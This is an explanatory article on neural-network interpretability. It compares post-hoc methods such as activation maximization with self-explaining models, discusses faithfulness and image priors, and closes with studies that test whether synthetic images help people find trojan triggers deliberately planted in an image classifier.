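# Post-hoc explanation by activation maximization and neural networks that explain themselves by construction

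## Explaining a trained network and building a network that explains itself

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks classify photographs, transcribe speech and write text, often very accurately. Anyone with access to a network can read all its weights, but this does not explain why the network labelled a given photograph "boat". Researchers have approached this problem in two ways. One is to apply a further procedure to the finished network to produce an explanation, for instance by searching for the picture that raises the network's score for "boat" as high as possible. The other is to design the network so that the quantities shown to the user as the explanation are the ones that produce the answer. The two approaches go wrong in different ways, and understanding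 why requires knowing roughly what a classifier computes.

### From an image to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In an example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier combines these with its weights and outputs ten numbers, one for each possible class. Each output is called a class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

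In the simplest design, each class has its own 3,072 weights. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_c$, which gives the score $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$ for class $c$ and image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that such a classifier is easy to explain, because the larger a weight is in magnitude, the more its pixel matters for the class.

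Deep networks have many layers of units between the pixels and the scores. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to the next layer. In convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, the same small set of weights slides across the picture, so one unit (here usually called a "channel") produces a map of activations with one value per position. The network that Simonyan and colleagues trained has 64 channels in its first layer and 1,000 class scores, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. A pixel influences a score through every layer in between, and its effect depends on the other pixels, so the weights no longer directly show how much each pixel matters.

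In the last step, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_k \exp(S_k)$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the two lower scores fall to −1 and −2, the probability of the leading class rises to 0.94, although its own score has not changed. Explaining a class's probability is therefore different from explaining its score, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

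Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Training needs an objective, which is a number that is small when the network does well on the training examples, and a method for finding weights that make this number small. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* sets out the task in these two steps. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. In the example above, if the first class is correct, a probability of 0.67 gives a cross-entropy of 0.41 and a probability of 0.94 gives 0.07. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. The training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

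Cross-entropy measures only how well a network predicts the correct labels. Weights that produce the right label in a way no person could follow score just as well as weights that produce it through steps a person could name. A designer who wants the network to use such steps has to add a term for this to the objective, with a coefficient that sets how much the term counts relative to accuracy.

### Two approaches

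A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a network after training, when its architecture and weights are already fixed. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as $g^* = E(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the trained model, $E$ the explanation method and $g^*$ the explanation. The notation shows that some of the explanation's content comes from $h^*$ and some may come from $E$.

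In a self-explaining model there is no separate $E$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave the idea a formal definition, starting from the linear classifier. Its inputs are things one can observe, each coefficient gives the direction and size of one input's contribution, and the contributions simply add up. To keep these properties in a more powerful model they replace the raw inputs with a small number of higher-level features, $h_i(x)$, and let the coefficients vary with the input:

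$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. Suppose one feature measures how strongly a diagonal stroke is present in a handwritten digit. If its value is 0.9 and its coefficient for "7" is 2, the feature adds 1.8 to the score for "7". The user sees the same two numbers that were used to compute the score.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make clear that the formula alone does not make a model interpretable. If a deep network computes the coefficients without constraints, they can differ greatly between two nearly identical images, and the model is as hard to interpret as any other deep network. The definition therefore also requires the coefficients to change slowly as the features change, and the training objective includes a term that penalises coefficients that do not behave like the local slopes of a linear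 model.

The contrast between the two approaches is older than this definition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) drew it in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* to motivate a network that classifies an image by its distances to a set of learned prototypes. They describe the usual practice as choosing an architecture for its accuracy, training it, and only then trying to interpret the result, which takes a modelling effort of its own. Different choices in that effort can give different explanations of the same unchanged network. It may then be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one classification, none of which is the real reason.

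Their main example is activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes a score as high as possible. The search tends to produce greyish images that mean little to a person, so researchers add a prior that favours natural-looking pictures. The resulting image then reflects both what the network computes and the prior, which was not part of the network's training. The prototype network, by contrast, calculates its class scores from the same distances it displays. Li and colleagues therefore call its explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". They also expect little loss of accuracy, since many different networks may be almost equally accurate and the extra terms in the objective favour the more interpretable ones.

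As a general charge against post-hoc methods, this is still an argument rather than a finding, because the experiments of Li and colleagues measure accuracy and display prototypes but do not compare rival post-hoc explanations of the same network. A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared several post-hoc methods and reported that most gave unstable explanations, which differed for nearly identical inputs. Instability counts against a method, but not decisively, because a deep network's computation can itself change sharply between similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also concede that post-hoc explanation may be the only kind available for a model that has already been trained. Li and colleagues claim only that their own alternative lets a person "partially trace" the path to a classification.

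The border between the two approaches is less sharp than their definitions suggest. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose that the interpretable parts of a model must lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Every unit in an ordinary network also lies on that path, but ordinary units lack a meaning that a person can rely on. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues that common image classifiers, which end by averaging their activations and feeding them to a linear classifier, are structurally analogous to self-explaining models. In hybrid models, part of the information reaches the output through a side channel that bypasses the interpretable parts. Gao and colleagues still count these models as interpretable by design, though with only partial fidelity. It seems better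 to ask how much of an answer passes through the interpretable parts than to sort models into two categories.

Writing out reasons for its answer does not make a language model self-explaining in this sense, because standard training does not tie the text to the computation behind the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that even reasoning that amounts to a valid proof need not match the steps the model performed. Written reasons are still testable evidence, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that they help to predict a model's behaviour, although some are badly misleading.

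### Faithfulness and plausibility

The property Li and colleagues call "loyal" is now usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its output will sound right because it imitates those explanations, but it need not have anything to do with the decisions. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge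 has no reason to doubt it.

The distinction matters a lot for evaluating explanations. Asking people which explanation is better measures plausibility. Less obviously, checking whether people perform better when shown an explanation also measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do well by trusting the predictions that come with highlighted content words, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasons. Comparing explanations with correct labels or human reasoning has the same defect, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show a bad reason.

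Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, mostly by intervention. If an explanation marks certain words or pixels as important, the experimenter removes them and checks whether the output changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two conditions. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds such models and so has an interest in the matter. The first condition is that the explanation must predict how much an intervention changes a score, to within a stated tolerance. The second is that the intervention must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. Blanking out half a photograph may produce an image unlike anything in the training set, in which case the network's response is little evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs. In the handwritten-digit example, the prediction is exact, since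 setting the value of the diagonal-stroke feature to zero without changing the coefficients lowers the score by 1.8.

Different tests rest on different assumptions, however, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature is that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently cannot be faithful. This looks doubtful, because two networks can make the same prediction on every test image through different computations, and two different explanations might then both be right.

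Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable should be verified by the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods. They cite attention weights, the numbers that many language networks use to set how much each word contributes to a given step. Some researchers had treated these weights as ready-made explanations, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful everywhere, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or range of inputs than classify it as faithful or unfaithful.

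Even perfect faithfulness would not be enough. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that the network applied to the input. This would be entirely accurate but of no use to anyone. For every method, post-hoc or built in, we should therefore ask both whether the explanation describes the computation and whether people read it correctly.

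Madsen and colleagues make nearly the same division, which they call causal and semantic faithfulness, and give an example in which the two answers differ. Suppose a model has an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's explanation may give exactly how much this variable added to a score, and an intervention will confirm the figure, but a person who reads the label will still misunderstand what the model relied on. The second question differs from plausibility, since this person may find the explanation perfectly convincing.

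Both questions are about how the model works. Oh and Jin stress that a faithful explanation of an accurate model shows how the model arrives at its predictions, but cannot by itself establish that the phenomenon works the same way. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, for example, a faithful explanation would point to the water.

### One prediction or a whole class

Some explanations concern a class in general and others concern a single input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reserves the word "interpretation" for turning an abstract class into something a person can look at, such as a typical image. It uses "explanation" for picking out the features of one input that contributed to one decision. Most authors use the words more loosely. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds from the same network.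 Their class images, made by activation maximization, show what raises the score for a class and do not depend on any particular photograph. Their saliency maps rank the pixels of one photograph by how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in each. Montavon and colleagues observe that such a map, for a photograph of a car, shows what would make the image more or less of a car, which is not quite the same as showing what makes it a car.

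The explanations from the prototype network of Li and colleagues are partly general and partly specific to one image, because the prototypes are the same for every input while the distances to them are computed for each image. Activation maximization produces the same picture for "boat" whichever photograph a user submits, so it cannot explain why that photograph was classified as a boat. Li and colleagues' objection about conflicting reasons for a single classification therefore applies more naturally to methods such as saliency maps. Their objection about the prior does apply to activation maximization, and its force depends on how the search works and how much of the picture the prior supplies.

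## How activation maximization makes an image for a class

Training adjusts a network's weights while the training pictures stay the same. Activation maximization instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture until the network computes a high score for the chosen class. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method for units inside a network in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They reasoned that the input a unit responds to most strongly gives a good first idea of what the unit does. Looking for such inputs in the training set leaves open how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of each caused the response, so Erhan and colleagues searched among all possible inputs. Simonyan and colleagues later applied the search to the class scores of a large photograph classifier, where the training labels show which class each output belongs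 to.

### The search

The search usually starts from an image of random noise. The network processes this image and computes its class scores, of which only one matters here, for example the score for "boat". Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the boat score with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, each number being the rate at which the score would change if that value increased. The next image is the old one plus a small multiple of the gradient,

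$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the image had only two pixel values, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and $\eta$ were 0.1. The first value would rise by 0.05, the second would fall by 0.02, and the score would rise by about 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.029. The network then processes the new image and the cycle repeats. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run it for 1,000 steps. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image instead of noise, with every value at zero, and add the average training photograph at the end, because their network had learned from photographs centred on zero.

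Climbing in this way finds only a local maximum, so different starting images could lead to different results. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised to find that most produced roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. But their networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits and patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, so the finding may not hold for large classifiers.

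The search also needs some limit on the image. In a linear classifier, doubling every pixel value doubles the part of the score that depends on the image, so the score has no maximum. Erhan and colleagues rescale the image after every step, so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) equals the average norm of the training examples. For a unit in the first layer, whose input is a weighted sum of the pixels, the result is then simply a picture of the unit's weights. Simonyan and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score instead, and look for

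$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 .$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much a large norm counts against an image. The penalty pulls every pixel that does not affect the score towards zero. Adding back the mean photograph then turns these zeros into the average colour, which probably helps explain why many such images look grey.

Simonyan and colleagues maximize the score and not the probability of the class, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. The gradient of the log probability makes this visible:

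$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k .$$

The second term is an average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by their current probabilities. A pixel that has no effect on the boat score will therefore still change if this lowers the score for "car", so the image will partly show the absence of a car. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability and got less distinct images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization* but are less sure why. They suggest that softmax may simply be hard to optimize through, although a reformulation meant to make this easier did no better in their trials.

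An image made by maximizing only the "boat" score may consist of features that raise the "ship" score just as much. Such an image would show what the network associates with boats but not how it distinguishes them from ships.

### Why the bare search ends in noise

Even with a limit on the norm, activation maximization on a deep network usually produces fine, noisy texture that the network scores highly, rather than a recognisable picture. This happens partly because very small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values and weights that all have a magnitude of 0.1, shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 3.1. A person would barely notice the change, and its pattern follows the signs of the weights, so it need not resemble anything.

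Photographs mostly vary gradually from one pixel to the next, so most of their content is at low frequencies, while edges and fine texture are at high frequencies. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient of a network's output often has large high-frequency components, so the search adds patterns that photographs hardly contain. Olah and colleagues attribute only part of this noise to layers that skip positions or merge small blocks of values into one, because backpropagation through these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also connect the noise with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

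The noisy image is a successful result of the optimization, because it shows one kind of input that the network scores highly as a boat. But researchers mostly want to know what raises the score in the photographs that the network will actually receive. To get closer to this, they restrict the search to images that look more like photographs.

### Priors, from blurring to trained generators

The simplest priors suppress high frequencies. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another blurs the image slightly after each step, which has much the same effect as a penalty that grows with frequency. Both also suppress real edges, as Olah and colleagues note, so some researchers replaced ordinary blurring with an edge-preserving filter. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures and obtained clearer images than any earlier version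 of the search.

Another approach is to require the score to stay high when the image moves a little. Before every step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or resizes the image, so the search in effect maximizes the average score over many slightly different versions. A noise pattern that works only when each pixel is in exactly the right place loses its advantage. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, change its size by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding.

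They combine these transformations with a change in how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave. The program can adjust these waves instead of pixels, scaled so that all frequencies start with equal energy. The program can still reach every image, and the score has the same maxima, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the search may arrive at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior, but they found that it reduces high-frequency patterns even with all other measures switched off. They also adjust for correlations between colours, which they measure in the training set, so some information about real photographs enters the search.

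A trained image generator is a much stronger prior. The generator is a second network that turns a point $z$ in a latent space into a realistic picture $G(z)$, and the search is for the $z$ that maximizes $S_c(G(z))$. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016. Olah and colleagues consider the results of learned priors the most photorealistic, but add that it may be unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the prior.

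Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object to generators for the same reason. They also found that the method of Olah and colleagues breaks down on newer networks. They used it to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The images contained far more high-frequency energy than the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection often used to train such networks. Older networks did not show this effect.

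Their own method, MACO, separates the magnitude of each wave, which is its strength, from its phase, which determines where its crests lie. It fixes every magnitude $r$ at the average for ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. High-frequency noise can then no longer accumulate, because the total strength at each frequency never changes. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments on human vision, in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. The method needs just two random transformations, added noise and cropping, and 256 steps.

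Fel and colleagues also measured how the priors affect the class score. With both cropping and added noise, their images for a vision transformer reached a score of about 5. Without cropping the score was 8.2, and without either it was 11.7. As these transformations were removed, a standard measure of the distance between the synthetic images and real photographs rose from 208 to 325. More natural images thus had lower scores, and the most natural ones were far from maximizing the score. The trade-off depends on the prior. The Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, with all its transformations, reached a score of only 3.2 on this network, and its images were also further from real photographs than those of MACO.

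### What a prior puts into the picture

To judge the objection of Li and colleagues, that the image mixes the network with the prior, it helps to translate penalties into probabilities. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that maximizing a score minus a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of

$$\exp\big(S_c(x)\big) \cdot \exp\big(-\lambda R(x)\big).$$

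The second factor works like a probability distribution over images, in which images with smaller penalties are more probable. Every penalty therefore implies an assumption about what images are like, even if the researcher didn't intend one.

For example, suppose two numbers describe an image, $x_1$ for how much of a boat's hull is visible and $x_2$ for how much water is visible, both relative to an average photograph. The boat score is $w^\top x$ with $w = (3, 0)$, so it depends only on the hull. If the penalty is half the squared norm, the search maximizes $3x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ and ends at $(3, 0)$, an image of a hull with no more water than average. This image matches what the classifier computes. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior in which the two features are independent.

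In real photographs, hulls and water mostly occur together. Let the prior reflect this with a Gaussian distribution of mean zero, unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. With $\Sigma$ for the matrix of variances and covariances, the search now maximizes

$$w^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $x = \Sigma w = (3, 2.7)$. The image shows almost as much water as hull, although water has no effect on the score, which is 9 at both (3, 0) and (3, 2.7). Only the prior term differs between these points. Under the correlated prior, a hull without water is so unusual that its penalty is 23.7, compared with 4.5 for a hull with the usual water.

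The problem becomes more serious when one compares this classifier with another that uses only the water.

| Weights for (hull, water) | Image with independent features | Image with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 2.7) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (2.7, 3) |

The two classifiers have nothing in common, and the first prior produces entirely different images for them. With the second prior, the images are nearly the same, and a person who saw either one could not tell which classifier produced it. Weakening the prior does not make the images easier to tell apart. If a coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the prior term, the solution is $\Sigma w / \lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ scales both features equally and their ratio stays the same.

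A prior can have this effect without containing any information about boats. If the two numbers are instead the brightness of neighbouring pixels, and we add a smoothness term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$, to the squared-norm penalty, the maximum moves from (3, 0) to (2, 1). The second pixel lights up although its weight is zero. Fel and colleagues consider images made with penalties or transformations faithful because, they argue, these methods depend only on the network under study. The smoothness example shows that this is too generous, even if brightness spilling into the next pixel is less likely to mislead anyone than an invented stretch of water. MACO's fixed magnitudes are computed from real photographs, so its images do not depend on the network alone either.

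For the same reason, optimization largely separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause when the prior is weak, but a strong prior brings the accompanying features back into the image. This limits a common argument for activation maximization, since Olah and colleagues prefer synthetic images to photographs from the training set partly because of this separation. They recognise the limit themselves when they arrange the methods on a scale, with misleading correlations as the risk at the strong end and a looser connection to real use at the weak end.

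Li and colleagues are therefore right that the image is a mixture, and in the example we can identify exactly which part has nothing to do with the classifier. But researchers still have reason to use a prior. Without any limit on the image, the linear score has no maximum, and with only a limit on the norm, a deep network yields noise that no one can interpret. Such an image may describe the network more accurately and still explain less. Li and colleagues accept that it explains less, but conclude that one should build a different network. Their network also needs a decoder to turn its prototypes into pictures, but they train that decoder together with the rest of the network.

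When explaining an existing network, it is more useful to treat each element of a synthetic image as a hypothesis to test. In the example, removing the water from (3, 2.7) leaves the score at 9, whereas removing the hull reduces it to 0. The same test is possible on a deep network, but the result is harder to interpret because the altered image may be unusual. Another check is to make images of the same class with several priors, since a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any one prior.

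### Sampling images instead of finding a maximum

Zhou and colleagues criticise activation maximization on different grounds. In a space with very many dimensions, the most probable point can look unlike a typical sample. A Gaussian distribution over thousands of pixels has its peak at the mean, yet nearly every image drawn from it lies far from the mean. A search that returns only the peak of the combined score and prior can therefore produce an extreme image unlike any in a collection of photographs. They apply this criticism to MACO and to VITAL, a 2025 method based on matching distributions.

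Their alternative, from May 2026, is to look for a whole distribution of images, $q$. It has to meet two demands: the average activation $s(x)$ of the chosen unit or feature must reach a set level, and $q$ must otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution has a simple form:

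$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, s(x)\big).$$

Each natural image's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and one image's activation is 4 units higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In practice a diffusion model takes the place of $p$. It generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, and the method of Zhou and colleagues also pushes the image towards higher activation at each step.

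They tested the method on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, and compared it with MACO at similar average activations (16.2 against MACO's 16.5). The new images scored 0.58 and 6.8 on two automatic measures of image quality, compared with 0.42 and 4.5 for MACO, and raters found a common meaning in them more easily. The quality scores are weak evidence about the explanations, because a generator trained on photographs will tend to make good-looking pictures whatever network it is paired with. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their own comparison for this reason.

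Sampling does not remove the influence of the prior. In the hull-and-water example with a correlation of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the new method gives a Gaussian distribution centred on (3, 2.7), the same point as before. The samples vary around it, so a careful viewer might notice that images with the same amount of hull contain different amounts of water, but most will still show plenty of water. The images now have a precise meaning, since they show what natural images look like when the activation is high, but they do not show which visible features produce the activation. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural. Their method is also slower than a direct search and needs more memory.

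### Images of sparse autoencoder features

The search works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and much current work applies it to something other than class scores or single units. Units often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that is active for two types of animal faces and also for car bodies. To separate such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that encodes a layer's activations as a list of numbers, usually a long one, in which only a few are not zero. It then rebuilds the activations from this list. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, write the two steps as

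$$\Psi(a) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\Psi(a),$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations and TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible. Each entry of $\Psi(a)$ is a feature, and the hope is that it stands for one thing. Nothing in the training supplies a name for it, however, and so researchers look for images that activate it.

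In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a small image classifier and ran activation maximization on the feature that was most active for golf balls. The image began as noise, developed circular shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik also changed the classifier's weights to suppress the main feature for churches, which reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left other classes nearly unaffected. This intervention is much better evidence that a feature matters to the classifier than a recognisable image is, because it does not depend on an image prior.

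Yamauchi and colleagues use the search to explain individual predictions. For a given photograph, they estimate how much each unit or autoencoder feature contributed to the predicted class, choose the top six and make one MACO image that maximizes the sum of their activations. They then use a model trained to match pictures with captions to find words for the image. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, the result was "whisker spots", while an older method that worked from the whole photograph gave "cushions". They also checked whether the synthetic images preserve the information behind the original predictions. On a vision transformer, their top-1 score for this was 0.11 without the autoencoder and 0.99 with it. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.83. Sparse features therefore seem to be a better target than ordinary units for some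 networks but not others.

Activation maximization can also be used to check the labels that people have given to directions in a network's activation space. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect concepts such as "horse" from a network's activations. The probes were right 81 percent of the time on average over 148 concepts. Probes trained without any examples of the concept, only examples of things that tend to accompany it, still reached 74 percent. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore use feature visualization to find out what a probe has learned. The choice of prior matters a great deal here, because if a prior adds grass to every horse, grass in the picture is no evidence that the probe relies on it.

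## What images made by activation maximization reveal and what they miss

In 2015, researchers at Google made the best-known discovery with activation maximization. They generated images for a photograph classifier's "dumbbell" class, and the images included an arm as well as the weight. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them, so it learned to treat the arm as part of the object. Test accuracy would hardly reveal this if most test photographs also contained an arm.

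The main attraction of the method is that nobody had to think of arms beforehand. To find the same thing by intervention, a researcher would have to suspect the arm first and then collect photographs of dumbbells with and without one. But the arm in the image may come from the prior rather than the network. This is unlikely if the prior only favours smooth images, but a prior learned from photographs could add an arm as easily as it added water to the boat. Even if the arm does come from the network, the image shows only that arms raise the score, not by how much or whether the network still recognises a dumbbell lying on the floor.

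Researchers also cannot judge from one striking case how often the method succeeds, because they tend to publish the images that make sense to them. To measure its success rate, they need networks whose peculiarities they already know.

### Faults planted on purpose

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made such a network by planting 12 faults, which they call trojans, in the convolutional network ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the picture. Four of the triggers are small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Another four are styles that change the whole picture, such as the look of jellybeans or wood grain. The last four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which makes the network label a photograph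 "cicada".

Casper and colleagues planted the fork by giving the label "cicada" to some training photographs that happened to contain a fork, about 1 in every 1,500 photographs, and then training the network for two more passes through the data. All 12 faults together lowered its accuracy on normal photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles produced the intended wrong answer in 82 to 100 percent of test pictures, but the objects did in only 31 to 43 percent. Some of the faults also work only on a particular kind of picture. For example, a strawberry patch makes the network label a red wolf a "goose" but doesn't do this with other animals.

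Casper and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people find the triggers. They applied nine methods to the network. Each method produced 100 images per fault, and the researchers kept the 10 that best met the method's own objective. Participants looked at these 10 images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The 1,000 participants were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

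Four of the nine methods were forms of activation maximization. Two maximized the score of the wrong class, for example "cicada". The other two maximized ten units in the layer before the scores, chosen because doubling their activation raised that score the most. In each pair, one method built the image from waves, as Olah and colleagues do, and the other used a small network to generate it. Most of the remaining methods searched for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into other pictures.

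The best method helped people find the right trigger 49 percent of the time, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest with the same network. Maximizing the class score with a generated image was among the four best methods, but the versions that built images from waves showed no convincing sign of success. Since both approaches maximized the same score of the same network, the difference must come from how they represented and searched possible images. Images of units inside the network were less useful than images of the class score. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a feature through many units together, and because many of the ten units had little to do with the trigger. None of the methods worked for the styles. Showing people all the images did best overall, though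 not by a statistically significant margin.

A success rate of 49 percent is about four times what guessing would achieve, so the images clearly carry information. It is still a poor result for a tool meant to find unknown faults, because an engineer who suspects a fault has no list of eight options. Planted faults also tend to have a strong association between trigger and answer, and Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find. They add that, with only 12 faults and one multiple-choice format, failure on this test is not strong evidence that a method is useless.

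They also tried 16 methods that mark the important pixels of a given picture, and made the task easier by using pictures that already contained the trigger patch. Most of these methods did not reliably locate the patch better than a simple program that marks edges. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another and records how the output changes, consistently beat that program. The two experiments are hard to compare, because one measured the overlap between a map and a patch and the other measured people's answers. But an engineer looking for an unknown fault will often have no picture of the trigger, and then only methods that create images can help.

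The 2024 contest suggests one reason activation maximization misses so much. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered a version that changed the pixels directly and used only weak priors. They found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the planted fault behind the features that the network normally associates with the class. For a linear example, suppose the "cicada" score is $3x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ measures how strongly insect wings appear and $x_2$ how strongly a fork appears. If the image must have a norm of 1, the maximum is at about $(0.95, 0.32)$, so the fork is three times fainter than the wings. If dozens of genuine cicada features contributed to the score, the fork would be fainter still. Tagade and Rumbelow tried to counter this with a different objective and a reward for variety among the images, but the tendency remained visible.

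Their entry came last of four on the 12 known faults, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' page for the contest. Yun and colleagues won and set a new record. They trained an image generator to produce patches that make the network classify other pictures as the target class, and penalised patches that resembled the class itself. In the cicada image, this penalty discourages features such as wings and leaves more room for the fork.

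Contestants could also look for four further faults whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Tagade and Rumbelow did better on these, correctly naming a spoon, a carrot and a chair without a list of options, but they guessed a Christmas tree where the trigger was a potted plant. Two entries, one by Yun and colleagues and one by Angus Nicolson, found all four. Nicolson used no synthetic images, but measured how sensitive the faulty network was to a long list of named concepts and looked for those to which a normal network was less sensitive. This comparison is powerful, but it needs a clean network trained for the same task, which often doesn't exist.

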